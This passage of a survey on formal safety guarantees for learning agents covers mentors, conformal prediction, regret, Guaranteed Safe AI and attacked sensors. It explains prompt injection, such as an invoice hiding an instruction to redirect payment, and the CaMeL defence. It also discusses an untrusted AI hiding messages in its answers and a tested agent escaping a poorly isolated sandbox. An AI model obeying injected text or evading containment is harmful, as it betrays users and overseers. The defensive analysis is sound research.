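A learner can also start with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, and update these probabilities as it observes more. If its prior gives world A a probability of 0.99, it presses the right-hand button. Its risk of death is 1 percent when averaged over the prior, but it is certain to die if it is in world B.

Plaut and colleagues (2024) point out that this approach requires a prior that includes the true environment or a good approximation of it, and updates that the agent can compute at least approximately. An agent can compute the updates for a short list of possible environments, but such a list rarely includes the real world.

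A learner with a prior can decide that a further experiment isn't worth it. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, with an even chance that this time never comes. Trying the uncertain action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failure at step 100, the probability that the action will ever give a reward is 1/103, so the agent stops trying it. The agent may miss the higher reward, but the trap theorem no longer applies to it. Whether an agent stops experimenting early enough to survive depends on its prior.

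Cohen and colleagues combine a prior with a mentor in an agent called *Mentee*. Its prior covers every computable environment, and a second prior covers the policies that the mentor might follow, including the true one. Mentee hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from the mentor. Both priors have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn. If rewards beyond some fixed horizon hardly count, two results hold with probability 1:

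Pr(Mentee hands over control at step t) → 0

lim inf ( V(Mentee) − V(mentor) ) ≥ 0

The second result means that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor would from the same position.

One experiment tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

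Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee has no overall safety guarantee. It explores only under the mentor's control, but it may enter a trap while acting on its wrong beliefs. The second result would still hold in that case, because the mentor would do no better from inside the trap.

A designer without data on an opponent may still know what the opponent wants. Puthumanaillam, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TAB-Fields*, consider a vehicle that has to intercept an adversary whose mission it knows, such as reaching a certain checkpoint within ten seconds. The vehicle sees the adversary only at monitored places. Their method starts from a distribution Q over physically possible paths and looks for the distribution P that satisfies the mission while staying as close to Q as possible:

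minimise Σ P(path) · log( P(path) / Q(path) )

This adds no further assumptions about the adversary's choices. In experiments with ground robots and simulated underwater robots, the method worked better than assuming a specific policy or ignoring the mission. But P is not a worst case, and an adversary who knew the method could choose a path that is unlikely under P.

### Caution over every plausible model

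A cautious learner keeps every model that its data have not ruled out, and takes an action only if it is safe in all of them. Cohen and colleagues list an earlier method for safe exploration that computes a confidence interval for the transition probabilities and plans for the worst case within it. In effect, the learner uses its data to build the uncertainty set of a robust POMDP.

For example, suppose the robot beside the five cells watches the obstacle for N steps and sees it move right in 20 percent of them. If each step is independent and the true probability p never changes, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 0.99,

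| p − 0.2 | ≤ √( ln 200 / 2N )

After 1,000 steps the margin is about 0.051, so p could be as high as 0.251. The obstacle needs two moves to get from cell 1 to cell 3, so if the robot crosses two steps after seeing it in cell 1, the risk could be as high as 0.063. This is above the risk limit of 0.05, so the robot has to wait. After 10,000 steps the margin falls to 0.016 and the highest plausible risk falls to 0.047, so the robot may cross.

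This works because watching the obstacle is harmless. In front of the two buttons, both worlds are plausible and neither button is safe in both. A cautious learner therefore needs a safe way to start and must be able to gather data from there. Plaut and colleagues (2024) describe two algorithms that learn unknown safety constraints without a mentor. Both need a strictly safe policy that is known in advance, and they assume that the agent observes the safety costs and gets periodic resets.

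Data also can't show that an event is impossible. If the obstacle has not jumped two cells in 1,000 independent steps, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of a jump is still about 0.3 percent per step. A shield needs a complete list of possible moves, so its designer needs some other reason to leave out jumps, such as the obstacle's top speed.

### Models that leave things open

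The learner's list may not realistically include a model that describes the whole environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that a complete description of the physical world would be far too large for an agent to use. Their work is part of *infra-Bayesianism*, a research programme in which a model may leave some things unspecified. In one of their examples, a household robot has fixed probabilities for its own movements, but only a set of possible probabilities for what people do.

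Formally, a model M gives each action a a convex set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. The environment may pick any distribution from this set in each round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened. The worst expected reward of an action is

f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E[reward | μ]

and the learner's regret over T rounds is

REG = max over environments that obey M of ( T · max f(a) − E[total reward] )

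The learner only has to do as well as M can guarantee. Suppose that under one true model, trips through the left aisle succeed at least 90 percent of the time, and that this model does not constrain the right aisle. A learner with low regret will eventually succeed on at least about 90 percent of its trips, whatever the workers do within that limit. If a second true model guarantees 95 percent for the right aisle, the learner will eventually succeed on at least about 95 percent.

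Appel and Kosoy prove that, for a class of models C that includes a true one, their algorithm satisfies

REG ≤ 2T · dec(C, ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

The term dec(C, ε), called the *decision-estimation coefficient*, measures how much reward the learner can still lose when it can hardly tell the remaining models apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, β limits the total error of the learner's predictions and α limits how much they overestimate its reward. For a finite class with |C| models, Appel and Kosoy give a prediction method with

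β ≤ ln(2|C|/δ)

α ≤ √T · ( 2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)) )

The algorithm works like a betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits reliably if the model is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. The algorithm sets the odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning and the predictions can't stay wrong for long. Another bettor profits if the market is too optimistic.

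Appel and Kosoy also apply the theory to tasks that consist of T episodes of H steps, with S visible states and A actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order √(H²S³AT). This bound assumes that, under at least one behaviour the model permits, the expected reward still to come in an episode never exceeds 1. It improves on an earlier bound of order T^(2/3) when there are many episodes. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T.

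### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* takes any program that predicts where people or vehicles will go and measures how wrong its past predictions were. The program can even be a neural network that nobody understands, and the method doesn't require a correct model of the environment.

Suppose a designer has n recorded runs that the program did not train on. For each run, the designer calculates a score s, which is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions of a pedestrian at any point in the run. To cover a new run with probability at least 1 − δ, the designer uses this rule:

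k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

r = the k-th smallest of s₁, …, sₙ

Pr(s_new ≤ r) ≥ 1 − δ

For example, if nine runs have scores of 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 27, 31, 38 and 55 centimetres and δ = 0.2, then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 38 centimetres. If the robot always keeps more than 38 centimetres, plus an allowance for the width of their bodies, between itself and the pedestrian's predicted position, it avoids touching the pedestrian in at least 80 percent of runs.

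The rule works because, ignoring ties, the new score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks when ranked with the old scores. It therefore has an 8/10 probability of being among the lowest eight. If k is greater than n, the rule gives no finite distance, so a 99 percent guarantee needs at least 99 recorded runs and a 99.9 percent guarantee needs at least 999.

This argument assumes that the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but runs recorded on weekday mornings and a new one on a Friday night may not be. Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption about both the design data and the real world. They note that statistical tests can show that this assumption is false, and that a conformal guarantee can't be trusted in that case.

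Even if the runs are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average across them. If 5 percent of pedestrians are children, a region that covers 95 percent of runs could fail for every child. The region also covers only people whose movements the program predicts, so it doesn't account for a pedestrian still hidden behind a van.

### When people react to the robot

A robot's own behaviour can break exchangeability. Suppose the nine recordings show people walking past a parked robot. When the robot drives among them at a distance of 38 centimetres, some people swerve or stop, and the program's errors grow. The designer records new runs and calculates a new distance. But the robot then drives differently, so people react differently, and the new recordings are out of date too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

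The process may converge. Suppose that when the robot keeps a distance of r centimetres, new recordings show that it needs a distance of 80 − r/2. Starting from 38, the designer gets 61, then 49.5, then 55.25, approaching 53.3. But if each extra centimetre changed the required distance by more than a centimetre, the corrections would get larger each time.

Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this kind of change an *endogenous distribution shift*. The proposed method repeatedly recalculates the regions and adapts the controller. Binny also models how the shift arises and gives conditions under which the process converges.

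*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* also changes the policy in stages, but uses adversarially robust conformal prediction to keep the safety guarantee. For example, if a policy change can increase any prediction error by at most 5 centimetres, adding 5 centimetres to the distance preserves the guarantee.

Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. *When Environments Shift* (2026) extends conformal regions to such cases. Suppose a designer knows that no event's probability differs by more than 3 percentage points between the recordings and the new environment. A region calibrated to cover 98 percent of the recorded conditions then covers at least 95 percent of the new ones.

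These repairs replace exchangeability with an assumption about how strongly people react or how much conditions can change, and somebody still has to justify the assumed 5 centimetres or 3 percentage points. A monitor may detect a larger shift during operation, but only after the shift has begun.

An agent's own choices can also mislead it about an opponent. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) studied pursuers that didn't know how sophisticated an evader was. The pursuers had a response prepared for each type of evader, and a classifier chose among these responses by predicting the evader's type.

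Switching between responses led to situations that didn't occur when the pursuers kept to one response. After the classifier trained on games that its own choices had shaped, it became more accurate and the pursuers earned more reward. A program that learned to pick responses directly from rewards earned even more, though it often didn't pick the response for the evader's true type. But these experiments drew the evader from a known list with known probabilities and measured average reward, so they give no safety guarantee.

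### Opponents that adapt

Suppose a self-driving car always gives way, and other drivers learn to cut in front of it. If the car had been firmer from the start, they might have stopped cutting in. Ordinary regret leaves this out because it compares the car's policy with alternatives while holding the other drivers' moves fixed. If they cut in every time, giving way looks best. *Policy regret* compares the car's results with what would have happened if it had followed another policy throughout, including how the other drivers would have reacted.

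Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studies this for games with hidden state. The game has T episodes of H steps. In episode t the learner uses policy σₜ, and the opponent responds with a policy gₜ that depends on the learner's last m policies. Write g(σ) for the opponent's response once it has faced σ for m episodes in a row. If V is the learner's expected reward in one episode, its policy regret is

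PR(T) = max over σ of Σₜ [ V(σ, g(σ)) − V(σₜ, gₜ) ]

Arora's algorithm achieves

PR(T) = Õ( H · √(H · β · d · T) + m · H · log T )

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Here d measures how complex the possible models of the world and the opponent are, and β measures how much statistical evidence the algorithm needs to reject a model. For a fixed problem, policy regret therefore grows roughly like √T. Arora also proves that no algorithm can avoid policy regret of order √(dT) in the worst case, even when the observations reveal the state and the opponent never adapts.

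The upper bound depends on three main assumptions:

- *Limited memory.* The opponent responds only to the last m policies. Arora also covers opponents whose memory fades geometrically.
- *Smooth responses.* A small change in the learner's behaviour, as it appears to the opponent, causes at most a proportionally small change in the response. This rules out a driver who behaves normally when the car leaves a gap of 2 metres but rams it at 1.99.
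- *Revealing observations.* If two models of the world differ in a way that matters, the learner's next few observations must differ measurably too.

Without a limit on the worker's memory, the problem from the two-button example returns. One worker might block the robot forever if the robot takes the left aisle on the first day, while another might do so if the robot takes the right aisle. The robot has to choose an aisle before it can tell which worker it faces, and this choice can reduce its reward in every later episode.

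### Low regret and safety

Safety depends on total regret, which keeps growing when regret is of order √T, even though the average per episode tends to zero. Suppose the only reward is one point for each episode without a collision, some fixed policy never collides, and the learner's regret after T episodes is exactly √T. The learner then has 100 collisions in 10,000 episodes, a rate of 1 percent, and 1,000 collisions in a million episodes, a rate of 0.1 percent.

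Regret bounds for repeated episodes also assume that the learner can restart after dying. Such a learner can press either of the two buttons and will then know which one is safe, so it dies at most once in a million rounds, which is very low regret. A learner that cannot restart still dies with probability at least ½ in one of the worlds.

Learning algorithms may even favour dangerous actions. Arora's algorithm is *optimistic*, meaning that it follows the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable model the data haven't refuted. This is an efficient way to learn, because either the policy earns a high reward or the results refute the model. A cautious learner instead plans for the least favourable remaining model.

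Rewards can also hide harm. If a delivery earns one point and a collision loses 50, a robot that makes 60 extra deliveries and has one extra collision scores 10 points higher. With a larger penalty, it takes more deliveries to offset a collision, but enough deliveries can still offset it when performance is measured by regret.

Plaut and colleagues (2024) avoid these problems by defining regret as the difference between two probabilities of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and by requiring total regret to tend to zero. Their agent meets this standard, but only if it can ask a mentor for help, similar inputs call for similar actions, and the mentor's policy belongs to a known class.

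## Whether guarantees can cover open environments and software agents

An *open environment* is one where nobody can list everything the agent might meet. All the models so far assumed such a list, even if it was long or the probabilities were unknown. An assistant program that reads e-mail, browses the web and pays bills works in an open environment, because any stranger can send it a message that its designers never imagined. Some researchers still want mathematical guarantees for AI systems in such environments, including very capable systems. Sceptics reply that a proof is only as reliable as the description of the world it uses, and that nobody can describe enough of the world.

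### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers equip an AI system with three things:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

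The verifier can check each output separately, so nobody has to understand the AI system that produced it. For example, a neural network could propose a schedule for a power grid, and the verifier could reject any schedule that might overload a line.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the weakness of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even a long test without failures is limited evidence of safety. A self-driving car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of completing a million test miles without a failure. With 95 percent confidence, that record shows only that the failure rate is below about three per million miles. They add that even this conclusion can fail if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Testing therefore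 also relies on assumptions about the environment, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much, but it does not have to be complete or exact. It can use probabilities where there is good evidence for them. Elsewhere it can give a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using such sets for people, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be an AI of human-level generality. A single system can combine a strict model of its own sensors with a much looser one of the people around it.

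*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the proposal, explains why a loose model can be enough. For example, a model can correctly predict that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. If the machine is safe at any temperature below 50 degrees, that prediction is enough for the proof. A model that permits everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is called a *sound overapproximation*. The shields of Carr and colleagues used the same principle, since extra transitions in the model made the agent more cautious but never less safe.

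The verifier can also take doubts about the model into account. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, and a policy provably stays safe in the model for all n. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the policy stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This bound falls as the number of steps grows, as with the robot's repeated crossings. It also requires a value for ε, which is hard to estimate for events nobody has thought of.

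### The objection that proofs only move the risk

The sceptic Andrew Dickson, whom the post quotes, argues that a proof can only be about a simplified representation of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that bugs in its software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped the computer. Dickson doesn't expect proofs that a drone will never hurt anyone or that a chatbot will never misinform anyone.

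In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. He also points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. A verifier that checks only outputs avoids this size problem, but the objection about world models still applies to it.

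In Li and colleagues' formula, the verifier proves the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the remaining risk is that the assumption A is false. For the warehouse robot, A consisted of a few checkable statements about carts and a camera. In an open environment, A must also include the claim that nothing outside the model matters, which observations can refute but cannot establish.

The post also quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who concludes that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because this would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that designers needn't formalise everything people value, and can instead specify which situations the system must stay out of. That makes the specification easier to write, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's doubt, which is about events that the model leaves out.

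People are especially hard to model. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asks how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model in which a person may do anything after reading a message is sound, but some of those reactions are harmful, so the verifier would have to reject every message, just as the cautious robot in a crowd rejects every path. To approve any message, the designer needs evidence that rules out some reactions. Data on how people respond to existing systems may not provide that evidence for a system more persuasive than any of them.

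Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the idea of useful sound overapproximations "risible". The same commenter approves of monitoring a system while it runs, but argues that monitoring would be pointless if the developers really had a guarantee. That argument is mistaken, because the guarantee applies only if its assumptions hold, and monitoring can reveal signs that they don't.

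### How far the replies go

Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification may allow a stated probability of harm. This is a fair correction, but a bound of one in a million depends on the world model just as much as a bound of zero does.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, so the objection counts equally against all of them. This is true, and it is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions to hidden ones, but it doesn't show that the explicit ones are accurate enough to rely on.

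They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems to me the weaker reply. A system needs only one working plan to cause harm, and it can choose circumstances it understands well, but a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might produce, including those that work for reasons nobody has modelled.

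The disagreement narrows once the defenders specify what the approach is for. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but says this does not replace work on the safety of general AI systems, because learned systems will remain better at many tasks. He adds that anyone can turn a program that only gives advice into an agent by writing a loop that carries out the advice.

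### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running from mid-2024 to late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries behind a verified "gatekeeper", and so to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only this way.

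ARIA has since stopped an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine-learning systems. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained his decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI had advanced faster than he expected, and he thought general models would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The money went instead towards open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

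ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first round continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can also use the model without it. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

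The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page has a funding call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. A separate team will then attack the software, which is a sensible way to test the assumptions as well as the proofs. If the attackers succeed and the proof is correct, either the specification permits something harmful or an assumption is false.

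ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the mathematics, so they don't settle the argument with the sceptics. But they postpone the demonstrations on physical systems that would have tested that argument most directly. Ammann agrees with the sceptics that as machines take over the search for proofs, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people examine these, for example by producing counterexamples.

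### Guarantees about an interface

A designer who can't describe the whole environment may still be able to describe everything that can reach the system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building machines that nobody can log into without the correct credentials. No one can list every possible attacker or method, but if the only way in is a login program that receives strings of bits, a proof can cover every possible string, and therefore every attacker who has to use that route.

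The guarantee doesn't cover someone with a stolen password, because the machine is supposed to let in anyone with the correct credentials. The proof also holds only if the hardware runs the program as written. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

Even so, this kind of guarantee has good practical evidence behind it. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers. Ammann reports that these tests used real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA reported that Dalrymple's leading candidate for a new demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that link power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall could guarantee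 that only properly authorised messages get through, but it could not guarantee that an authorised command, such as one to open a valve, is wise.

An interface can also limit what an untrusted AI does with its answers. A capable system might hide a harmful message in an otherwise correct solution. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring proof that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information. If there are k acceptable solutions, the choice can convey up to

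log₂(k + 1) bits

Choosing among 1,000 acceptable schedules for a power grid can convey about 10 bits. An essay or a large program has so many acceptable versions that the limit hardly restricts anything. This raises the question of what fraction of economically valuable work such checks could cover.

### Text that an attacker can write

A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that open web pages, send e-mail or make payments. The model receives both the user's request and the tools' results as text. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts text where the agent will read it, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, an attacker may have hidden an instruction in the invoice to send the money to a different account.

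An attacker can choose the content of a web page that an agent observes, and can deceive physical sensors too. The agent can remove a state from its belief support only when it observes something that would be impossible in that state. Since anyone can write that a supplier has changed its bank account, the agent could read this whether or not it is true. An agent that kept a correct belief support would therefore rule out no states after reading it.

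A language model keeps no such list of possible states, and the text can do more than mislead it about facts. The agent's policy picks an action from the history of observations and actions, and the attacker writes part of this history. If h is the history so far and σ is the policy, the attacker succeeds if

there is some text z that the attacker can write for which σ(h, z) is harmful

An agent's behavior on ordinary web pages is weak evidence of how it will behave under attack, because the attacker will look for the unusual text that works. A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts still lets some through if the attacker keeps trying, and a real attacker can also learn from the failures.

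The approaches in earlier sections don't help much when applied to the text itself. Nobody can list every harmful text, and an attacker has no reason to keep a contract. A detector trained on past attacks depends on future ones being similar, but attackers will try to make them different. The designer can, however, control which actions the text can cause.

### A design that limits what the text can do

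Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, take this approach with a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested, and says that the details are in the notes of their last meeting. CaMeL deals with the request in four steps:

1. A first language model, which sees the user's request but not the notes, writes a short program. The program opens the notes, finds Bob's address and the name of the document, fetches the document and sends it.
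2. A second language model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For instance, the policy may allow the agent to send a document only to people who already have permission to read it. If a check fails, the interpreter stops the action or asks the user.

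An attacker who has tampered with the notes can't add a step to the program, because the first model never reads them. The attacker may still cause the second model to return a false address. Separating the two models doesn't prevent that, but the security policy stops the document from being sent there, because the person at that address has no permission to read it.

Whatever the untrusted text contains, the agent is guaranteed to use its tools only as the user's program and the security policies allow. Like a shield, the interpreter doesn't have to detect whether a text is malicious. The guarantee would hold even if the attacker controlled the second model's entire output.

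It also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request loses the protection. The interpreter and the tools must work correctly, the labels must be accurate, and the policies must forbid what the user would want forbidden. Even without an attacker, the first model can misunderstand the request and write a bad program.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with simulated tools for e-mail, banking, travel and other work. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Its language models also processed almost three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run. These drawbacks seem modest for an agent that handles money, but CaMeL has more difficulty with tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text. If a user says "do whatever this e-mail asks", the first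 model can't write the program without knowing the e-mail's contents.

The guarantee does not cover several kinds of harm. A web page can still cause the second model to write a false summary, and the user may act on it. An attacker may be able to infer private information from indirect signs, such as how many times the program uses a permitted tool. If the interpreter prompts users for approval too often, they may start to approve everything. CaMeL enforces the specification that no tool acts against the policy, which is much weaker than requiring the agent to cause no harm.

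### Assuming that a test is isolated

CaMeL can control only the actions that go through its interpreter. More generally, any guarantee about an interface assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the world. Developers who test whether an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack make a similar assumption, that the agent can reach only simulated targets, so a successful attack would do no harm.

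The assumption is false if someone misconfigures the test and leaves it connected to a real network. The developers' model of the test then omits a possible transition from the test to a real organisation's computers. An action that would be harmless in the intended test can therefore do real damage, and the model used to compute the shield gives no basis for blocking it.

The second cart in the warehouse would have broken the robot's assumptions by accident, regardless of the robot's goal. An agent being tested on its ability to break into computers is searching for routes, so it is more likely to find one that its developers overlooked. Even if nobody has used a connection by accident in a year, such an agent may soon use it once it starts looking.

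Isolation is at least easier to check than human psychology, because developers control their own networks and can inspect them. A verified firewall could guarantee that no message leaves a test. But Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware could link a proof to a particular system, though Ammann still counts this among the open problems. Even then, developers would have to make sure that the firewall covered every connection out of the test.

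## What becomes impossible when an assumption is removed

A better proof might do without some of the assumptions described so far. One can test an assumption by removing it and looking for a policy that still works. If such a policy exists, the assumption was only convenient, but if every policy fails, the designer needs that assumption or another in its place.

The robot beside the row of five cells is simple enough to test this way. It crosses at cell 3, and its guarantee depends on a limit on the obstacle's speed, a known set of starting cells and correct sensor readings.

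### Speed and starting position

Without a speed limit, the obstacle could be in cell 3 one step after any sighting, so every policy that ever crosses leads to a collision in some permitted run. The robot can guarantee safety only by never crossing, which means it cannot also complete its task.

How strict the limit has to be depends on the length of the row. Suppose the obstacle moves at most v cells per step, the sensor that reports its cell is wrong by at most e cells, and the robot has waited w steps since the last report. If that report placed the obstacle d cells from cell 3 and the robot knows nothing else, crossing is safe exactly when

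d > v(w + 1) + e

In a row of five cells, d is at most 2, so if the obstacle moves one cell per step, the robot cannot tolerate any sensor error or delay. In a row of seven cells with the crossing in the middle, d can be 3. The robot could then tolerate an obstacle speed of two cells per step, a sensor error of one cell, or a delay of one step, but only one of these at a time.

If we assume instead that a gate keeps the obstacle out of cell 3 during each crossing, we no longer need the speed limit.

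The robot can more easily do without knowing the obstacle's possible starting cells. Without that knowledge, it cannot safely cross until an accurate camera has ruled out cells 2, 3 and 4. If the camera covers only cell 3, the robot has to wait forever.

### When two situations look the same

Now suppose an attacker may have hacked the camera, which covers cells 2, 3 and 4 and shows them empty at every step. The camera could be working correctly with the obstacle in cell 1, or the attacker could be making it show empty cells while the obstacle is in cell 3.

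The robot has the same history in both situations, so its policy must treat them alike. Even if it tosses coins, it crosses with the same probability in both:

Pr(gets across, working camera) = Pr(collides, hacked camera)

A robot that never collides when its camera is hacked will also never get across when the camera works. Faster computers and better learning algorithms don't change this, because the robot would still have only the same history to act on.

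Suppose two behaviours of the environment, including its sensors, produce the same observations whenever the agent takes the same actions. At every step, any agent has then seen the same things under both, so it chooses each action with the same probability, and each history has the same probability under both. If no action is safe under both, as with the two fatal buttons, no policy can guarantee safety. If some action is safe under both, as waiting is here, the agent can stay safe but must give up any task that requires telling them apart.

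Often two situations produce similar histories rather than identical ones. If no event in the robot's history differs in probability by more than δ between the two situations, then

Pr(gets across, working camera) ≤ Pr(collides, hacked camera) + δ

For example, suppose the camera is faulty rather than hacked, and misses the obstacle at random in 1 percent of looks. A robot that crosses after one clear look always gets across when the obstacle is in cell 1 and collides only 1 percent of the time when it is in cell 3. Here δ is 0.99, so the robot can be both useful and fairly safe. An attacker who controls the picture can reduce δ to zero, whatever the camera's error rate in ordinary use.

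### Half the sensors

A second camera that the attacker hasn't reached would make the two situations look different. But if one camera shows an empty row and the other shows the obstacle in cell 3, the robot can't tell which is correct. With three cameras and at most one attacked, it can use the reading that the majority share.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove an exact version of this for machines that follow linear equations:

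x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers that describes the state, such as positions and speeds, and y(t) is the readings of p sensors. The designer knows the matrices A and C, and there is no random noise. The attacker controls at most q sensors, always the same ones, and the designer doesn't know which. The attacker adds e(t) to the readings, where e(t) can be anything for the sensors the attacker controls and is zero for the rest.

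The designer can recover the state from T rounds of readings if and only if, for every z other than zero, more than 2q sensors have a non-zero entry in at least one of

Cz, CAz, …, CA^(T−1)z

The vector z is the difference between two possible starting states, so any such difference must show up in more than 2q sensors.

To see why 2q is the limit, suppose states a and b produce different readings in only 2q sensors, and divide these into two groups of q. If the true state is a, the attacker makes the first group report what it would report in state b. If the true state is b, the attacker makes the second group report what it would report in state a. In both cases, the first group's readings fit b, the second group's fit a, and the other sensors' readings fit both, so the readings can't be used to determine which state is the true one.

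Suppose an attacker controls q of the p sensors. The designer can recover the state only if any two different states produce readings that differ in more than 2q sensors. Readings can differ in at most p sensors, so 2q must be less than p, and the attacker must control fewer than half the sensors. A system with five or six sensors can therefore tolerate at most two attacked ones.

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all linear systems reach this limit after n rounds. "Almost all" here means that matrices picked at random would reach the limit with probability 1, but engineers don't pick them at random. In the researchers' test on a model power network with 35 sensors, only one sensor measured a generator's rotor angle directly, and nobody could recover the state without it. Attacking that sensor alone would have prevented recovery, so the researchers exempted it from attack.

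Fawzi and colleagues prove that no controller can bring the system to rest fast enough despite attacks on any q sensors unless the state can be recovered despite those attacks. If two starting states produced the same readings under attack, the controller would send the same commands in both cases. The difference between the two runs would then evolve as if there were no controller, so it might not shrink fast enough for both runs to come to rest.

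Avoiding a bad state can require less information than identifying the current state. Suppose a robot has two sensors that each report an obstacle's cell, and an attacker controls one of them. If the reports are 1 and 5, the robot can't tell where the obstacle is, but it may cross at cell 3 because the obstacle can't reach that cell from either position. The attacker can prevent this by always reporting cell 3. With half its sensors attacked, the robot can therefore stay safe, but it may never get to cross.

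The threshold is useful only if the designer can justify the limit q. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) also assumes a maximum number of attacked sensors, and that the set of attacked sensors is unknown but never changes. Fawzi and colleagues defend the fixed set by arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. But if three out of five sensors run the same flawed software, an attacker who finds the flaw may control a majority at once.

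An attacker may also take over actuators, such as motors and valves. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the state when the designer can limit the number of attacked inputs and outputs. But knowing the state may not be enough to stabilise the system. Fawzi and colleagues note that generally no control law can do so when an attacker controls actuators.

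### Maps that an attacker can change

A designer can sometimes stop trusting one source of information by relying more on another. *Secure Minimum Time Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty* (Ivanov and Campbell, 2018) studies a robot that gets its map from a server. An attacker may have changed the map, but the robot's own sensors and controls still work.

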